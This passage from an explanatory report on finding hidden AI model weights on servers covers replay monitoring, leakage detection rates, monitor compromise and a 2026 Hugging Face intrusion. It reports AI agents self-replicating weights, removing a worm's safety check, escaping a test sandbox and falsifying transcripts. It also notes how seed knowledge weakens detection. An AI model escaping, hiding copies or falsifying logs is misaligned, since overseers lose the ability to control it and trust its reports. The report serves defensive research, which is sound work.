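where A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ determines how strongly each reply counts. Suppose q is 5 per cent and λ is 10. A suspicious reply multiplies the score by 10.5, while an ordinary one halves it. On an honest server these effects cancel out on average, because

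0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1

The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that an honest server ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Another 0.5 per cent covers the chance that the estimates of q are too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts and even if the operator checks after every reply. This guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay like those used to estimate q, so a software update may require measuring q again.

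The researchers tested sequences of 250 replies. When the intruder did not know the seed, the method caught every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. It raised no alarm on honest ones. An intruder who knows the seed can make the changes look more like rounding differences, and the results were then mixed:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences caught within 250 replies |
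|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |

The last two models send each token through only some of their parts, and small rounding differences may change which parts they use. Their honest replies contained more mismatches, which made the hidden data harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to establish the cause.

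The team also tested a simple alarm built from Rinberg and colleagues' rules. It flagged none of the sequences from the intruder without the seed but nearly all of the honest ones. The comparison is a little unfair because Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine evidence over time, but the result shows why an operator needs a rule for doing so.

A leak too slow to detect can still expose short secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, the eight-GPU host would need about 60 years to leak server B's file, but it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, which it produces in roughly half a second. The operator should therefore keep keys and other short secrets off the server where it can.

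Neither replay method can detect a dormant weight file, because both examine replies and a file that no program has opened doesn't affect them. Server B could pass every test while its 119 GB sat on the disk. It could also pass if a second runtime used the file but sent its replies over a connection that the trusted record doesn't cover.

### The monitor may also be a computer

Many monitors run their own software, which an intruder might also compromise. Most servers have a management processor, a small computer that reports temperatures and power use and can restart the machine. Some also have a data processing unit, a network card with its own processors that can inspect traffic. Both are convenient for taking measurements because they keep working when the main operating system fails. But they also have firmware and administrator accounts, and they often share a network with the host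 they monitor. An operator who relies on one needs separate evidence that it has not been compromised.

The MIRI working paper takes this objection further. It cites research in which a change to a chip's chemical make-up created a hidden flaw that even an electron microscope could hardly reveal. It concludes that rival states should stop looking for one complex chip that both can trust. Each side would instead supply its own devices, built from different parts, and nothing would leave the site until their results agreed. This makes a hidden flaw less dangerous, but if the devices disagreed, that would not show which one was wrong.

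Most operators face a less powerful opponent and can focus on keeping the monitor simple. Neither a glass splitter nor a clamp around a power cable runs software, so an intruder on the host cannot log in to either. The equipment that stores and analyses the measurements does run software, but it can be on a separate network that accepts data from the sensor and sends nothing back.

The replay machine needs the most care because it has to run a large model and reads the same prompts as the host. If a malicious prompt exploited a flaw in the host's runtime, replaying it on identical software could let the intruder into the replay machine as well. Rinberg and colleagues recommend isolating the machine, if necessary from every network. The MIRI paper also proposes dividing the job in two. A powerful but untrusted machine would run the model without seeing the host's answers, so it could not fake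 a match by copying them. A much simpler trusted device would then compare the two sets of answers.

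## What lab replications and real intrusions show

In two lab studies from 2026, researchers let AI agents break into test machines and run models on them. The results suggest what traces a hidden model might leave. That July, AI agents broke into a real company, and the investigators published detailed accounts of the records they used.

### Copies that nobody tried to hide

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed AI agents to take over a vulnerable test server and start a working copy of a language model on it. The largest model the agents copied, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters stored at just under 1 byte each. Its weights take up about 119 GB, the same as the undeclared file on server B.

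Once an agent had control of a server, it checked the GPUs and disk space, copied the weights, installed vLLM, started it and sent test requests. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In a separate demonstration, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, with no human help after the first prompt.

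An intrusion like this leaves a lot of evidence, including new weight files, new serving processes, GPU activity and a large transfer. Even over an hour, a 119 GB transfer would average 33 MB per second, which a traffic meter outside the host would record.

The table shows how far the agents got, excluding runs where the model refused the task. The Claude models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because they had no access to their own weights.

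| Model controlling the agent | Runs | Copied the weights | Started a server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |

These percentages depend heavily on whether refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate was 19 per cent excluding refusals but 7 per cent over all runs.

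For detection, the number of runs that copied the weights matters more than the number that produced a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 runs but produced only 6 working copies. In 6 of the other 26 runs it never started a server, and in the remaining 20 the server never answered a request. Qwen3.6-27B copied the weights 11 times without starting a server. A monitor that examines replies would miss all of these failed attempts, but a disk inventory could find the weights.

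Air and colleagues say that detection is possible in principle, but they give four reasons why it is hard in practice:

- The agents transferred the weights in several different ways.
- They set up each copy with different folders, start-up scripts and settings.
- Large model transfers and GPU servers are routine at companies that work with AI.
- The agents can make new copies faster than human responders can find and remove them.

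Varied methods and settings hinder a search for known patterns more than they hinder a verifier with a list of approved files. Installing vLLM adds programs and libraries to the server, so Keylime might flag the installation even under a policy that ignores weights. Air and colleagues did not test this. Most of their targets were containers, and Keylime's sample policy skips the layered file systems that containers use, so the operator would need a broader policy.

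Distinguishing hidden weights from legitimate work is harder. An AI company may expect to see a new 119 GB file and a busy GPU on a server, so only a declared inventory can show that this particular model shouldn't be there.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Air and colleagues argue that human responders are too slow, citing a median detection time of 10 days from a 2024 report by Mandiant, a company that investigates intrusions. The median was 11 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, according to its 2025 report.

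A chain that made one copy at a time, taking 30 to 60 minutes per copy, could reach 240 to 480 machines in 10 days. But it would need that many vulnerable servers with enough GPU memory, and Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle outside the lab.

Mandiant's medians are also an imperfect guide to hidden models because they cover all kinds of intrusion, many of which use far less computing power than a language model. They also leave out undiscovered intrusions, so they probably understate how long a well-hidden intruder can remain.

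Air and colleagues' test servers had no intrusion detection, endpoint security software (which watches for suspicious activity on each machine), web-application firewalls, or limits on repeated requests. The study measured whether agents could make copies, not whether they could conceal them, so it can't show how often a defender would find a copy, hidden or not.

### A worm that borrowed its model

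*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines, that uses a language model to plan its attacks. A team led from the University of Toronto released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines running Linux, Windows and the software of small connected devices. Over 15 runs of one week each, the worm gained administrator control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and started copies of itself on 20.4.

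These were copies of the worm's program, not of a model's weights. The team had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so it ran the language model on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. Infected machines sent their requests back through the chain of infections to the starting machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Five of the 33 machines represented GPU servers but had no physical GPUs in these runs.

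This set-up also shows why a check for weights on one host can miss an undeclared model's activity. An infected machine with no weights on it could pass even a perfect storage test while a model elsewhere directed it. An investigator would need network records to find that connection.

Guan and colleagues tested copying weights separately, on the five GPU machines with real GPUs attached. The agent started with administrator credentials, so the test did not include the break-in. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent), the agent installed the worm, started a local model and launched a new copy of the worm that used that model. Ordinary replication, without a local model, succeeded in 30 of the same 32 attempts.

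With so few attempts, the true success rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 51 to 82 per cent. Air and colleagues' overall rates include the break-in, so it is fairer to compare only the runs in which their agents had already gained administrator control. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 35 (83 per cent) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 (57 per cent). The worm's 68.8 per cent falls between them, which suggests that installing a model on a suitable server is no longer the hard part for such agents.

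As in the Palisade study, the defences were weak. Every machine had at least one known vulnerability and could reach every other machine, and none had endpoint detection, antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues left out concealment features to avoid producing more dangerous malware. The worm therefore left consistent traces, such as connections on unusual ports and new login keys. They warn that these traces come from the design of their prototype and that a future worm might not leave them.

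### Measuring a worm that can edit its own logs

The worm could change its own code, including the part that wrote its logs, so Guan and colleagues did not rely on those logs alone. After each run, a separate script logged in to every machine and looked for running processes, active services and leftover files. Another check, run from the hypervisor, tested whether the worm still had control. The published results include an infection only where the logs and the independent checks agree.

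This is a sensible way to measure a worm that does not hide. It would be weaker against a kernel rootkit, because the script still relied on each machine's own operating system.

Agents sometimes edited the worm's code. The program contained a check meant to stop it from running outside the lab, but on some machines the check mistakenly blocked new copies. Several times, an agent found the check, removed it and tried again successfully. The network restrictions, which the hypervisor enforced from outside the infected machines, continued to work. This supports keeping both enforcement and measurement out of the suspect software's reach.

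In another run, the team accidentally packaged the test network's management passwords with the worm, which then spread very quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the agents by hand but missed one, and it spread through the network again. They left this run out of their main results. It suggests that a search can miss a remaining copy even when the searchers know what they are looking for, they have full access to a small network, and the program has no concealment features.

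### Records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research published a study of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

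| Record | Who held it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts and preserved storage | OpenAI | Staff did not at first see how serious the activity was |
| Transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions | OpenAI | Agents falsified parts of some transcripts |
| Messages and files the agents exchanged | OpenAI | The main collection left out smaller message boards |
| Files in an account the agents used at another company | The other company, with copies preserved by OpenAI | Only what the agents stored there |
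| Hugging Face's investigation records | Hugging Face | Only Hugging Face's side of the attack |

OpenAI had relevant evidence before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network scanning, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had made an internal store of software packages unavailable, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the package store offline and preserved its storage, including evidence that a simple rebuild would have destroyed.

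Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An operator looking for hidden models could likewise have evidence and fail to act on it. Better attestation would not have helped if staff had judged its alarms harmless too. OpenAI says its newer system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this judgement in hindsight.

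The strongest evidence came from comparing the two companies' records. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. To prevent this match, the agents would have had to change records at both companies. Hugging Face also published its own technical description of the attack, which Fortune (2026) covered, so the public does not have to rely only on OpenAI.

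METR's investigation was less independent because it relied on records supplied by OpenAI. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. A small fraction of the activity was missing from these records. Because there was so much material, the team used AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The team did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation.

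### When the transcript shows the wrong command

METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did this to make it look as if they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they developed a technique that made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. METR describes every case it saw as small in scale.

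OpenAI's report appears to conflict with METR's. It says that agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors receive. The two reports may be describing different records or different attempts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so its study does not resolve the difference.

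Whatever the explanation, METR's finding applies to serving logs. If an entry shows the wrong command when the host writes it, a hash chain or a remote copy will preserve the error. To catch it, an investigator needs a second record from a different layer, such as the kernel's list of programs that ran, and has to trust that the agent did not control that layer too.

On 19 July, agents gained control of the kernel on one OpenAI machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report does not describe any use of those credentials to alter the monitoring. Even so, a monitor's evidence is less reliable when its credentials can be reached from the machines it watches.

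### No reported hidden weights, but one overlooked checkpoint

OpenAI's report describes no hidden or planted model weights. The agents ran commands and scripts on Hugging Face's machines and took credentials, datasets and source code. The report doesn't describe a search for hidden weights using storage accounting, so it is only indirect evidence that there were none.

OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected cluster. This is a good way to remove whatever the agents left behind, but like an erasure test, it doesn't show what was there before.

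OpenAI's attempt to shut down its own models is more informative. By 23 July, the company had reported that all work involving the responsible family of models had stopped and that their weights were locked down. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights, which it describes as having low traffic. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone had hidden this checkpoint, yet OpenAI took six more days to find and stop it, even though it controlled the systems and had good reason to look.

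The report doesn't explain why it took so long. One plausible reason is that a search based on activity can easily miss a little-used model. An inventory of every storage location would not depend on how much the model was used, but it would require knowing all the locations.

### Implants that did try to hide

Concealment has played a central part in other intrusions, although none of the following three involved model weights.

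In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used hidden software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to tap more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The software changed the exchanges' operating system to hide its own processes from the usual listings. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, discovered the software after investigating why some text messages had failed to arrive.

Stuxnet, a worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, used a kernel driver to hide its files on USB drives. VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, discovered the worm in 2010 while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting.

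In 2015, the security company Kaspersky described malware from the Equation Group that could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from more than a dozen brands. It could also create a hidden storage area that survived reformatting. Kaspersky's researchers discovered this ability by analysing recovered malware modules, not by noticing a shortage of disk space. They also noted that most drives let software write new firmware but have no function for reading it back, which is a serious obstacle for a verifier trying to account for a drive's reserved areas.

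Chance played a large part in the discovery of both the Greek implant and Stuxnet, as people noticed faults associated with the hidden software. A dormant weight file is less likely to cause such a fault because no program is using it. But these implants were tiny compared with 119 GB of weights, so they would barely have affected a storage balance. Cases like these also give a biased picture of concealment, because an implant that never caused a fault or left a recognisable file might still be unknown.

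### The missing experiment

Neither lab study tested whether investigators could find deliberately hidden weights using attestation or storage accounting, and neither August report describes such a search. The lab studies reasonably indicate the size and speed of an unconcealed copy, but they can't be used to estimate a detection rate because nobody was defending the machines. The Hugging Face case shows how investigators can combine records from separate companies, but it gives no example of weights they had to find. The older implants show that intruders can deceive an operating system for months or years, but not how well they could hide something as large as a language model.

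A direct test would need one team to prepare servers, some with hidden weights and some without, and a second team to examine them without knowing which were which. The clean servers would have to run ordinary AI workloads for the test to give a useful measure of false alarms. The hidden models should include dormant files as well as running copies.

The test would also need a fair number of servers. If the investigators found hidden weights on all 20 affected servers, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 affected servers and no misses, the upper limit would fall to about 3 per cent. The result would still apply only to the kinds of concealment the first team had tried.
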